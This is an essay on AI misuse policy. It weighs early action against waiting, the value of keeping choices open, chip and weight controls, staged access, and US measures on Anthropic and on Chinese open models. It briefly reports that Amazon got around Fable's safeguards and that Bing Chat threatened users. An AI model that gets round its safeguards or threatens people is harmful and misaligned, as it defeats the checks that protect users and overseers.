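| Danger | Who wanted to do it | What made it difficult | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or 20 nuclear states by 1975 | Some governments | Scarce materials, treaties, pressure from allies | Seven at most |
| Terrorism with a weapon of mass destruction by 2013 | A few groups and individuals | Materials, skill, secrecy | No mass killing with a nuclear or biological weapon |
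| A million biological casualties | A few people, or nobody if by accident | Materials, skill, laboratory safety | Disputed |
| Criminal use of encryption | Many criminals | Very little | Common |
| Abuse images from open models | Many offenders | Very little | Common |

The two warnings that clearly came true concerned harmful things that many people wanted to do and could do alone with software, without building a weapon or completing a long series of difficult steps. The warnings about nuclear and biological weapons concerned rare events that required scarce materials, unusual skills or an organisation. Five well-known cases can't establish a general law, and somebody could choose others. But the pattern fits what happened with AI in 2026, when criminals and spies quickly adopted easy methods of breaking into networks and nobody is known to have used a model to start an epidemic.

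Preventive action probably explains part of why fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy warned. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working towards nuclear weapons, and both did. Inspectors could also watch for enriched uranium. But Sweden gave up its programme largely by its own choice, and many other countries never wanted a bomb, so treaties don't explain the whole difference.

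It is harder to credit prevention for the outcome of the 2008 forecast. The WMD Commission (2010) was still repeating its warning over a year later, so it evidently didn't think the world had done enough. Terrorists may have been less interested in such weapons, or less able to make them, than the commission feared. The claim that a warning prevented a disaster is believable only if people acted on the warning and their actions made the disaster harder to bring about, as inspections did for nuclear weapons.

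The US government also acted on its warning about encryption, but anybody could copy the software or print it on a T-shirt, so officials had nothing like uranium to control. Open-weight models are also easy to copy and hard to control. Where a person can do all the harm with a computer, as with abuse images, misuse is likely to follow soon after the capability spreads. A biological attack still requires materials that governments can try to control. Cyberattacks require no scarce materials, but defenders can repair the systems attackers target.

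A good forecast of AI misuse should include a date, a level of harm and the action that would prevent it. Kennedy gave numbers and a condition. Rees and Pinker agreed on a threshold, although the outcome of their bet depends on a disputed fact. The prediction of "chaotic asymmetry" has neither a threshold nor a date, so nobody can show that it was wrong.

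## Why acting before diffusion can be worth more than acting after

Acting before a capability spreads means acting on a forecast, and past warnings about nuclear terrorism and encryption show how wrong forecasts can be. Governments and companies that wait will have better evidence, but they may no longer be able to act on it. Claim 7, that action must come early, depends on whether the ability to act that they would lose by waiting is worth more than the evidence they would gain.

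### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they learn of them while they can still change the technology. At first change is easy, but nobody knows what the effects will be. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a government could easily have restricted cars, but it could hardly have foreseen motorways, suburbs and smog.

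*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that little is known early on about the effects of new technologies because the technologies are still changing. Many of their effects also appear only when people build them into products, use them on a large scale and reorganise the economy around them.

AI models fit this description only in part. A developer can test a model before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and so may learn early that the model has a dangerous skill. But the developer can't test how many people will use that skill to attack or how quickly defenders will respond. It also gives up control of a model's weights on the day it publishes them, whereas cars took decades to become hard to restrict.

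Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that people cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with Collingridge's work in depth. Collingridge favored introducing technologies in small steps over banning whatever governments can't predict. He wanted people to notice mistakes while they are still minor, and to prefer technologies that are easy to correct. By those standards, releasing a closed model in stages is better than publishing its weights at once. But Collingridge also wanted many people to share in such decisions, which counts against leaving them to a few companies.

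### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have worked out how much keeping a choice open can be worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that damage the environment, and the French economist Claude Henry published similar work the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a choice between preserving a forest and clearing it for farming. Clearing the forest is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is.

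Suppose the farmland would be worth 120. The forest will be worth either 200 or 20, with equal chances, so its expected value is 110. An owner who has to choose today should clear the forest. But if she can wait a year and find out what the forest is worth, she will keep it if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 20. Even if the delay reduces the value of the farmland to 110, she can expect 155, which is 35 more than she would get by clearing the forest today. That gain is the quasi-option value. If she would learn nothing during the year, waiting would lose her money.

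The gain from keeping a choice open, which economists call quasi-option value, may be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which this value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Few other studies have measured it. For AI, too, quasi-option value can't replace an estimate of how much harm a model might do.

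A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. It therefore has some reason to wait even if it thinks the model is probably harmless, as long as it expects to learn something in the meantime.

A government deciding whether to regulate faces a more complicated choice, because its policy may also be hard to undo. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait for better information. But pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, and which is larger depends on the case.

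A licensing system for AI models would create an agency with staff and a budget. Large companies that had learnt to comply might want to keep the system because it would put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. Removing US restrictions on encryption took court rulings and several policy changes. So it is only partly true that a government can act now and change its mind later.

### When failing to act can't be undone

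In Arrow and Fisher's work, the irreversible step is going ahead with a project. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, considered cases where failing to act has irreversible effects. For example, if the trout in a polluted lake die out, a less desirable fish may take their place, and the trout may not return even after the water is clean.

Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if someone who doesn't act during it expects that acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever they learn in the meantime. The prospect of better information strengthens the case for acting in such a period, because new information has no value to someone who can no longer use it. A period can be critical even if later action is physically possible, as long as it wouldn't be worth the expense, as with tracking down every copy of a published model.

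The result is less clear if the damage is temporary or becomes irreversible only after a delay, because there may still be time to learn and respond. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not they control the pollution. If people would learn more by letting it continue, the case for early control is weaker.

A developer's last chance to take any measure that depends on controlling a model's weights is just before it publishes them. Governments have no such single deadline. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, governments could still help hospitals fix their software and influence what happened to the next model.

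### A model with two periods

A simple model combines these considerations. Suppose a government can act before a capability spreads or wait until afterwards. The capability is dangerous with probability q, and if it is and nobody acts, the loss is L. Acting costs c, whether early or late. Early action prevents a share e1 of the loss, and late action a share e2. If the government waits, it finds out whether the capability is dangerous and acts only if it is.

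A government that acts early always pays c, and it can still expect to lose whatever its action fails to prevent:

c + qL(1 − e1)

A government that waits pays c and suffers the remaining loss only if the capability is dangerous:

q[c + L(1 − e2)]

Early action is therefore better when:

qL(e1 − e2) > c(1 − q)

The left side is the expected harm that only early action would prevent. The right side is the expected loss from a false alarm, meaning action against a capability that turns out to be harmless. If the capability is dangerous, the government incurs c whether it acts early or late, so c doesn't affect the choice in that case.

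Suppose that q is 0.1, L is 1,000, c is 20 and e1 is 0.6. If late action would prevent only 10% of the loss, the left side is 50 and the right side is 18, so the government should act early. If late action would prevent 50%, the left side is only 10, so it should wait. The table gives the expected total of losses and spending:

| Policy | If late action prevents 10% | If late action prevents 50% |
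|---|---|---|
| Act early | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, then act if the capability is dangerous | 92 | 52 |
| Never act | 100 | 100 |

The two columns differ only in how much control the government loses by waiting. With these numbers, it should act early if late action would prevent less than 42% of the loss. In the right-hand column, early action is much better than never acting but worse than waiting, so a government that didn't consider waiting would act too soon.

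Early action can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. If late action would prevent only 10% of the loss, early action is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 4%. If late action would prevent 50%, the chance has to be above about 17%.

The model assumes that the government always notices the danger in time, which makes waiting look better than it is. A careful spy might use AI for years before anyone found out. If the government noticed in time only half the time, waiting would cost 76 even in the right-hand column, and early action would again be better. Waiting is the better choice there only if the government notices in time in more than five cases out of six.

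The model may also overestimate the value of early action, because it assumes that acting on a false alarm does no more harm than acting when necessary. An unnecessary restriction that nobody can remove may do damage for years. If the harm from a false alarm were 60 instead of 20, the right side of the formula would be 54, and the government should wait even if late action would prevent only 10% of the loss.

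Nobody knows the true values for any AI capability, but e2 varies between measures. It is close to zero for keeping a model's weights private once somebody has published them. It is higher for fixing software flaws, because a fix still protects whoever installs it before an attack. It can also be low for a measure that takes years to prepare, if the government starts only once attacks begin. The case for early action is therefore strongest for measures that depend on controlling the model or take a long time to put in place.

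### Whether inevitability makes action pointless

Even if misuse is inevitable, acting early can reduce the harm it does. Inevitability is a good objection to a policy that aims to prevent every attack, but most policies can succeed without doing that. Suppose that a capability would lead to 20 successful attacks a year until defences are ready in three years, or 60 in all. If the capability spreads a year later and the defences are still ready on time, there will be 40 attacks instead of 60. If defenders also use the extra year to halve the damage that each attack does, the total harm falls by two-thirds.

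In the two-period model, certainty about the danger strengthens the case for early action. If q is 1, a false alarm is impossible, so the government gains nothing by waiting for evidence. It should act early whenever doing so prevents more harm than acting late and preventing that harm is worth more than c. The objection therefore also needs the premise that early action wouldn't work.

Delaying the spread of a capability doesn't always reduce the number of attacks. If defenders start work only when the capability spreads, delaying the spread by a year also delays the defences by a year, and the same 60 attacks happen a year later. People would still gain a year of safety.

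Another form of the objection is that somebody will always get around a restriction. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, considers a similar problem in an essay on slowing AI development, though he is mainly concerned with losing control of advanced AI rather than with misuse. He calculates that if the leading developer stopped, improvements in training methods would let a rogue developer with a tenth of its computing power catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He therefore doubts that restrictions on computing power could hold for decades, but he thinks they could provide a delay of at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

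Believing that something is inevitable can also help make it happen. Carlsmith imagines a country that expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It expects a 60% chance if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so the country may well prefer to go slowly too. Because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, a country that assumes its rival will rush may cause a race that could have been avoided.

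AI developers can fall into the same trap if each publishes a dangerous model because it assumes that the others will. But Carlsmith points out that this reasoning has no effect on malicious actors or on anyone who doesn't believe in the danger.

### The dispute over waiting for proof

Many politicians and researchers want better evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, and called for an approach based on evidence and science. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI. Seventeen researchers argued more moderately that risks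 should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

This is a reasonable position if false alarms are expensive and late action still works. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will overlook some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

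Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had business connections that their article didn't mention.

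These comparisons show that an industry can abuse a call for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is doing so. Business connections are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but the argument may still be right. By 1965, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers for years and counted how many died. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons. Casper and colleagues also chose cases where the warnings were right, whereas the history of encryption would have suggested the opposite lesson.

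Their argument about different kinds of regulation is more convincing. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence.

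They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models with the government, having independent experts assess them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. When they compared the EU with six countries in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a requirement to report incidents.

People who would rather wait have a good reason to support process rules. In the two-period model, waiting is better than acting early only if late action still works and the government is very likely to notice the danger in time, and process rules make noticing more likely. The seventeen researchers also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the researchers gave regulators no particular role in either. The two sides therefore disagree less about gathering evidence than about restricting what developers can do.

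Process rules have limits because some evidence appears only after a model has spread, such as how criminals use it when nobody can watch them. Fisher and Hanemann recognised this problem when they wrote that the case for control is weaker if people learn more without it. A closed release gives less complete evidence, but gives it while the developer can still withdraw the model. A report about the misuse of published weights can help defenders and the developers of later models, but it comes too late to stop those weights from spreading.

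Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. The same objection could apply to q in the two-period model. But a government still has to decide whether to act early or wait, even if it gives no estimate. If it waits when late action would prevent only 10% of the loss, it is acting as though the chance of danger were below about 4%.

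### The cost of false alarms

If q is 0.1, nine out of ten early actions will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose that a government faces 100 such capabilities, and that late action would prevent only 10% of the loss from each. If it acts early every time, it will spend 2,000 and can expect to waste 1,800 of that on false alarms. On average, it will still be 3,200 better off than if it had waited. Acting early can therefore be a sensible policy even if it produces mostly false alarms for a long time.

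But people may stop cooperating after dozens of false alarms. Carlsmith warns that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. If companies and foreign governments began to ignore the warnings, early action might prevent only 25% of the loss instead of 60%, and it would then be no better than waiting. A false alarm also keeps a useful model from scientists and security teams.

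Delay can lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that safe superintelligence could greatly extend human lives. He still thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if each year reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. But he criticises people who want near-proof of safety before ending a pause, because each extra year can still lead to deaths even when it barely reduces the risk.

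Holding back one model with dangerous cyber skills sacrifices far less than pausing AI development altogether. But by the same reasoning, a developer should release the model once another month would no longer add enough protection for defenders to justify the delay.

### Building the brakes

Before they have proof of danger, governments can develop the ability to slow AI down and decide later whether to use it. Carlsmith recommends this, calling it "building the brakes". He considers the case for it stronger than the case for slowing down immediately, because governments can leave the brakes unused if the danger turns out to be small.

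In the two-period model, brakes make late action more effective. Suppose late action would prevent 10% of the loss without preparation and 50% with it. A government that prepares and then waits can expect a total of 52 plus the cost of preparation. Preparing and waiting is better than acting early if preparation costs less than 8, and better than waiting unprepared if it costs less than 40. If a false alarm would cost 60, acting early becomes the worst of these choices, and preparation is worthwhile at any cost below 40.

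A country could restrain AI development with a law that forbids a developer to proceed until a neutral body has confirmed that its model meets safety standards. Carlsmith compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any, so a body can have the power to stop a product without controlling it. Restraint between rival countries is harder, because each would fear that inspectors might pass its technical secrets to the other. Governments could monitor the large data centres that train AI, but Carlsmith thinks reliably detecting secret research would require much more frightening surveillance.

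A government with the power to stop a model that helps terrorists might abuse that power to stop one that helps the opposition. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making it transparent and giving the rules an expiry date. An expiry date would also limit the harm from a false alarm, because an unnecessary restriction would end unless somebody made the case for renewing it.

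To use such brakes against misuse of an open-weight model, a regulator would have to learn of a dangerous skill, judge the evidence and act before the weights were published. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published the weights only two weeks after its announcement.

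## Limiting who gets access

Nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading, works best if the barriers are in place before they are needed for a particular model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out one of the most complete nonproliferation plans for AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplies training data.

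"Superintelligence Strategy" treats rival superpowers differently from terrorists. It argues that superpowers will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. Threats work less reliably against terrorist groups and small pariah states, which are less predictable, so the paper recommends that governments keep dangerous AI away from them, as they already try to do with enriched uranium, the ingredients of chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens. For AI, this would mean controlling chips, model weights and the use of finished models.

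### Chips, weights and customers

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers to have a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. They would also update the chips' built-in software so that a chip could shut itself down in the wrong country. A chip can estimate its location from how long signals take to travel between it and several known places. The estimate is accurate only to tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is enough to tell which country the chip is in.

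The case for controlling chips rests on a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. A group with few chips therefore can't expect to train a frontier model. But a terrorist doesn't need to train one if he can download it and run it on chips rented from a law-abiding company. Chip controls can delay developers who might publish a dangerous model, but they do little to stop people from misusing it once it is published.

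Information security protects weights and unpublished research from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies give access to a model's weights only to staff who need them and vet applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows, and that governments warn companies about hackers' methods. They want protection against well-funded terrorists and employees who believe that everyone should have the weights. They don't try to keep out a superpower's spies, because doing so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

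They accept this gap because they think publication may be far more dangerous than theft by a superpower. A government that steals a model is unlikely to start a pandemic with it, whereas any terrorist can download published weights. They therefore propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

AI safeguards apply to people who use a closed model through its developer's service. The developer trains the model to refuse requests that would help terrorists, and filters both requests and answers. It also checks who its customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need can get help that an anonymous user can't. Governments would test these safeguards, partly because much knowledge about weapons is secret. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of licensing, since most agencies lack the expertise and the best methods can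 change every year. They suggest the law could instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to do great harm.

Several imperfect safeguards can be strong together. If four safeguards each stop 80% of attempts, and they fail independently, only 16 attempts in 10,000 get past all of them. The true figure would be higher, because a trick that defeats one safeguard will often defeat another.

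| Measure | What it controls | Whom it could stop | Whom it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Advanced chips | Groups and small states that want to train their own models | Anyone who runs a published model on rented chips |
| Information security | Weights and research | Criminals, terrorists and disloyal staff | A superpower's spies |
| AI safeguards | Use of closed models | Customers with harmful aims | Anyone with a copy of the weights |

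### Between open and closed

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few users or a few components. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, explains that this gives researchers time to find the risks at one stage before the next begins. Such research can take weeks, months or sometimes years. When open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, a developer that waits years may find that a rival has already published a similar model.

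*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of access in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but was clearly useful to science, researchers could apply to download the weights, much as they now apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

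A sandbox is much safer than letting approved researchers download the weights, because one leak can make them public permanently. If 1,000 researchers each have a copy and a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, by accident or on principle, the chance of a leak within a year is about 63%. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

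Licence terms are a weak substitute for such controls. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway. Access tiers also require developers to agree on what counts as dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July an open-weight DeepSeek model, which anyone could download, was scoring higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons skills, so the DeepSeek model may have been less dangerous, but developers had no common standard for judging that.

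Testing every model before release would help settle such questions, but it would limit access only if a bad result had consequences. In 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, citing safety concerns, under a framework it had written itself and with no outside oversight.

Vetted access reserves the most dangerous skills for approved users and gives everyone else a safer version. In June 2026 Anthropic offered its strongest model in two forms, Mythos 5 for selected organisations and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for the public. Defenders could use the model's full cyber skills, and other customers could still use it for ordinary work. But anyone who got around Fable's safeguards might have much the same abilities as the approved users.

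### What the US government tried

The US government has tried both monitoring and intervention. In October 2023 President Biden asked for advice on open-weight models. In July 2024, after reading 332 public comments, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, measure how long capabilities take to move from closed models to open ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. It acknowledged that the evidence might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

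Waiting was reasonable in 2024 if that year's models weren't very dangerous, because the government could still restrict later ones. But monitoring prevents misuse only if it leads to action. In July 2026 CAISI measured the kind of lag the agency had asked about, and put GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models in cyber skills. The government could not directly stop Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing a stronger model the following month.

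The government did have power over Anthropic. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes how the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic cut off its customers' access to both models. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that, according to the government, gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

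The order came on 12 June. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

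The episode shows how quickly a government can withdraw a closed model. But nationality is a poor guide to intent. The order covered a British hospital's security team as well as a Russian spy, but not American criminals. It also took Mythos away from defenders for two weeks. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the order prevented an attack, although such evidence might well be secret.

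The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and the company agreed without being ordered to. This did less damage because customers lost nothing they already had. But OpenAI told reporters that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, and its head, Sam Altman, wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

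### Misuse and dependence on Chinese models

Restrictions on American developers don't apply to the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American usage in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

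The congressional report of 20 November deals mainly with this dependence. The House Select Committee on China announced the findings in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The House Homeland Security Committee compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. Models could be even harder to remove, since anyone can adapt a copy, rename it and build it into another product.

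Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists some of the committees' 12 recommendations. The government would ban Chinese models from its own systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. An order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committees also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

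These measures could protect agencies from hidden faults in the models, although Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about what the faults might be. They would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. A ban on Chinese models in American government offices would not have stopped the attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions. The programme for American models could make misuse easier. If it succeeds, more people will be able to download capable models, and lawful access to frontier models would help the developers catch up through distillation. Careful testing before publication would reduce this risk only if the programme held back the models that failed.

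AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials discussed a milder step, making companies say on their websites whether they use Chinese models. This might embarrass a company such as Airbnb into switching, but a criminal would ignore it. As of 20 November, officials had not restricted or punished the Chinese developers over these models. One US government website had used a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

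Controls on chips and distillation could instead slow the developers whose models criminals later use. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* cites a CNBC report that tighter chip controls and limits on distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. The Chinese state-owned newspaper also quotes an analyst who thinks a long halt in chip shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Both predictions could be right, since the gap could widen at first and American influence could decline later.

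| Measure | Effect on dependence | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems | Reduces it | Almost none |
| Disclosure by companies | May reduce it | Almost none |
| New American open-weight models | Reduces it | Could increase it |
| Controls on chips and distillation | May reduce it by slowing Chinese developers | May delay it |

American companies have their own interests in this debate. Știrile ProTV's *De ce Trump şi JD Vance au intervenit personal*, a Romanian news report, mentions a letter in which Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, warned Congress against restricting open models too early. Open models bring Nvidia customers beyond the few large AI companies. Those large companies would face less competition if the government restricted open models.

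### Whether the limits would hold

A given AI capability gets harder to contain as it takes fewer chips to produce. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10,000 chips today, and that the number falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it takes about 41. Inspectors could keep track of the sites that have 10,000 chips, but they could hardly monitor every room with enough chips by then. A limit that works at first will fail unless the government keeps extending it to smaller users.

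Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that a temporary delay is still valuable, particularly if defenders use it as Helen Toner proposes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that tests before release could give defenders useful time. But they expect the delay to be a few months at most, and they worry that governments will rely on it instead of preparing. One discovery that made training much cheaper could then end the delay without warning, and the damage would be greater because nobody had built defences. This is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but it doesn't show that a short delay is worthless.

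Restrictions also bind people only where somebody enforces them. An American liability law would be hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing, and enforcement can be poor even for American products. AsiaOne mentions cases in which people smuggled Nvidia chips to China and went unpunished.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rivals can cooperate when they fear the same thing. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. China might guard its AI chips for the same reason. The argument is more convincing for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. A pandemic would kill people in China too, while hackers with links to the Chinese state have used open-weight models to spy on other countries. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that the Chinese government has ordered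 the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", so the government would have to give up some of its aims to keep the best models closed.

But an agreement wouldn't need to include every country. Only a few companies can train an open-weight model close to the frontier, so an agreement among the governments that oversee them could delay everyone else's access to such models.

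### Who loses access and who decides

Limits on access also take the benefits of open models away from honest users, such as a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers. Under such limits, the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in would have had to wait for approval or work without a suitable model.

Customer checks, the usual way to limit access, should work well for a university virologist or a large software company. They suit a school or a small water utility less well, since it may have no security staff to apply for access. Such organisations often have the weakest defences, so a list of approved partners could leave out those that need help most. A developer could reduce this problem by giving access to security firms that serve many small customers.

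Whoever approves the customers also gains power. A company could favour its business partners, and a government could favour its political supporters or refuse its critics. According to NTIA, one benefit of open weights is that they spread control of the market beyond a few large developers. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing, which avoids one form of this danger because an agency can't punish a company by refusing it a licence. But their customer checks still let developers decide who gets access to the most dangerous skills. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make unfair decisions easier to challenge, although a government acting under an emergency order may offer neither.

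Enforcement may also require surveillance. Bostrom's remedy for technologies of mass destruction was to watch everybody, but controls on AI could begin with much less. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without reading anyone's messages, and a chip that reports its location only to within tens of kilometres reveals little about its owner. But once a dangerous model can run on a home computer, the government must either monitor private computers or accept that it can no longer contain that capability. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan also includes closer scrutiny of AI companies' staff, including sharing information about dismissed employees judged to be security risks.

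### When extraordinary measures are justified

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay offers a way to judge such measures. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on expected rather than proven harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be, especially if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same danger.

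The order to Anthropic had all three features to some degree. Nobody had publicly reported an attack that used the flaw in Fable's safeguards. The burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and officials imposed the order without a new law. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary tests before release much less extraordinary. They call export controls on chips a modest step, but not an effective way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

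Their main objection to going further is that AI is not like nuclear material. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts could be at least partly enforced because a bomb requires scarce nuclear material. The main techniques for building AI models, however, are widely known, and rival states can catch up within months. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that advanced chips can fill the same role as uranium. Chips are also physical and hard to make, but a developer needs a large number of them only once, to train a model that other people can copy without limit, whereas every bomb needs its own nuclear material.

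Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that the restrictions would keep growing. To enforce nonproliferation fully, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. They ask whether supporters of nonproliferation would also require approval for every release or limit where researchers may travel. Hendrycks and colleagues at least partly answer this, since they would ban the publication of expert virologist models and prefer not to license developers.

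One precedent gives some hope that lawmakers can stop at such a line. In 1995, after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped somebody commit a crime. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that terrorism with dynamite helped bring about much wider government surveillance.

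By their test, the case for banning publication is stronger for virologist models than for models with strong cyber skills. Legitimate biologists can use a closed model after an identity check, and most don't need the weights. A mistake could lead to a pandemic, and defences against one take a long time to build. The ban would still be precautionary, so it would need good evidence that such a model could help someone make a weapon, not just answer written questions. In cybersecurity, defenders need the same skills as attackers, and GLM-5.3 is already public. Banning the publication of its successors could still give defenders a few more months, but it would also deprive many of them of a useful tool.

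## Building defences before the capability spreads

A ban on publishing dangerous models would only delay their spread, so its value depends on what defenders do with the extra time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made this point in a 2025 reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the case for worrying about misuse, including that people will attempt massively harmful attacks and that the world can't yet reliably stop them. She rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent powerful AI models from spreading.

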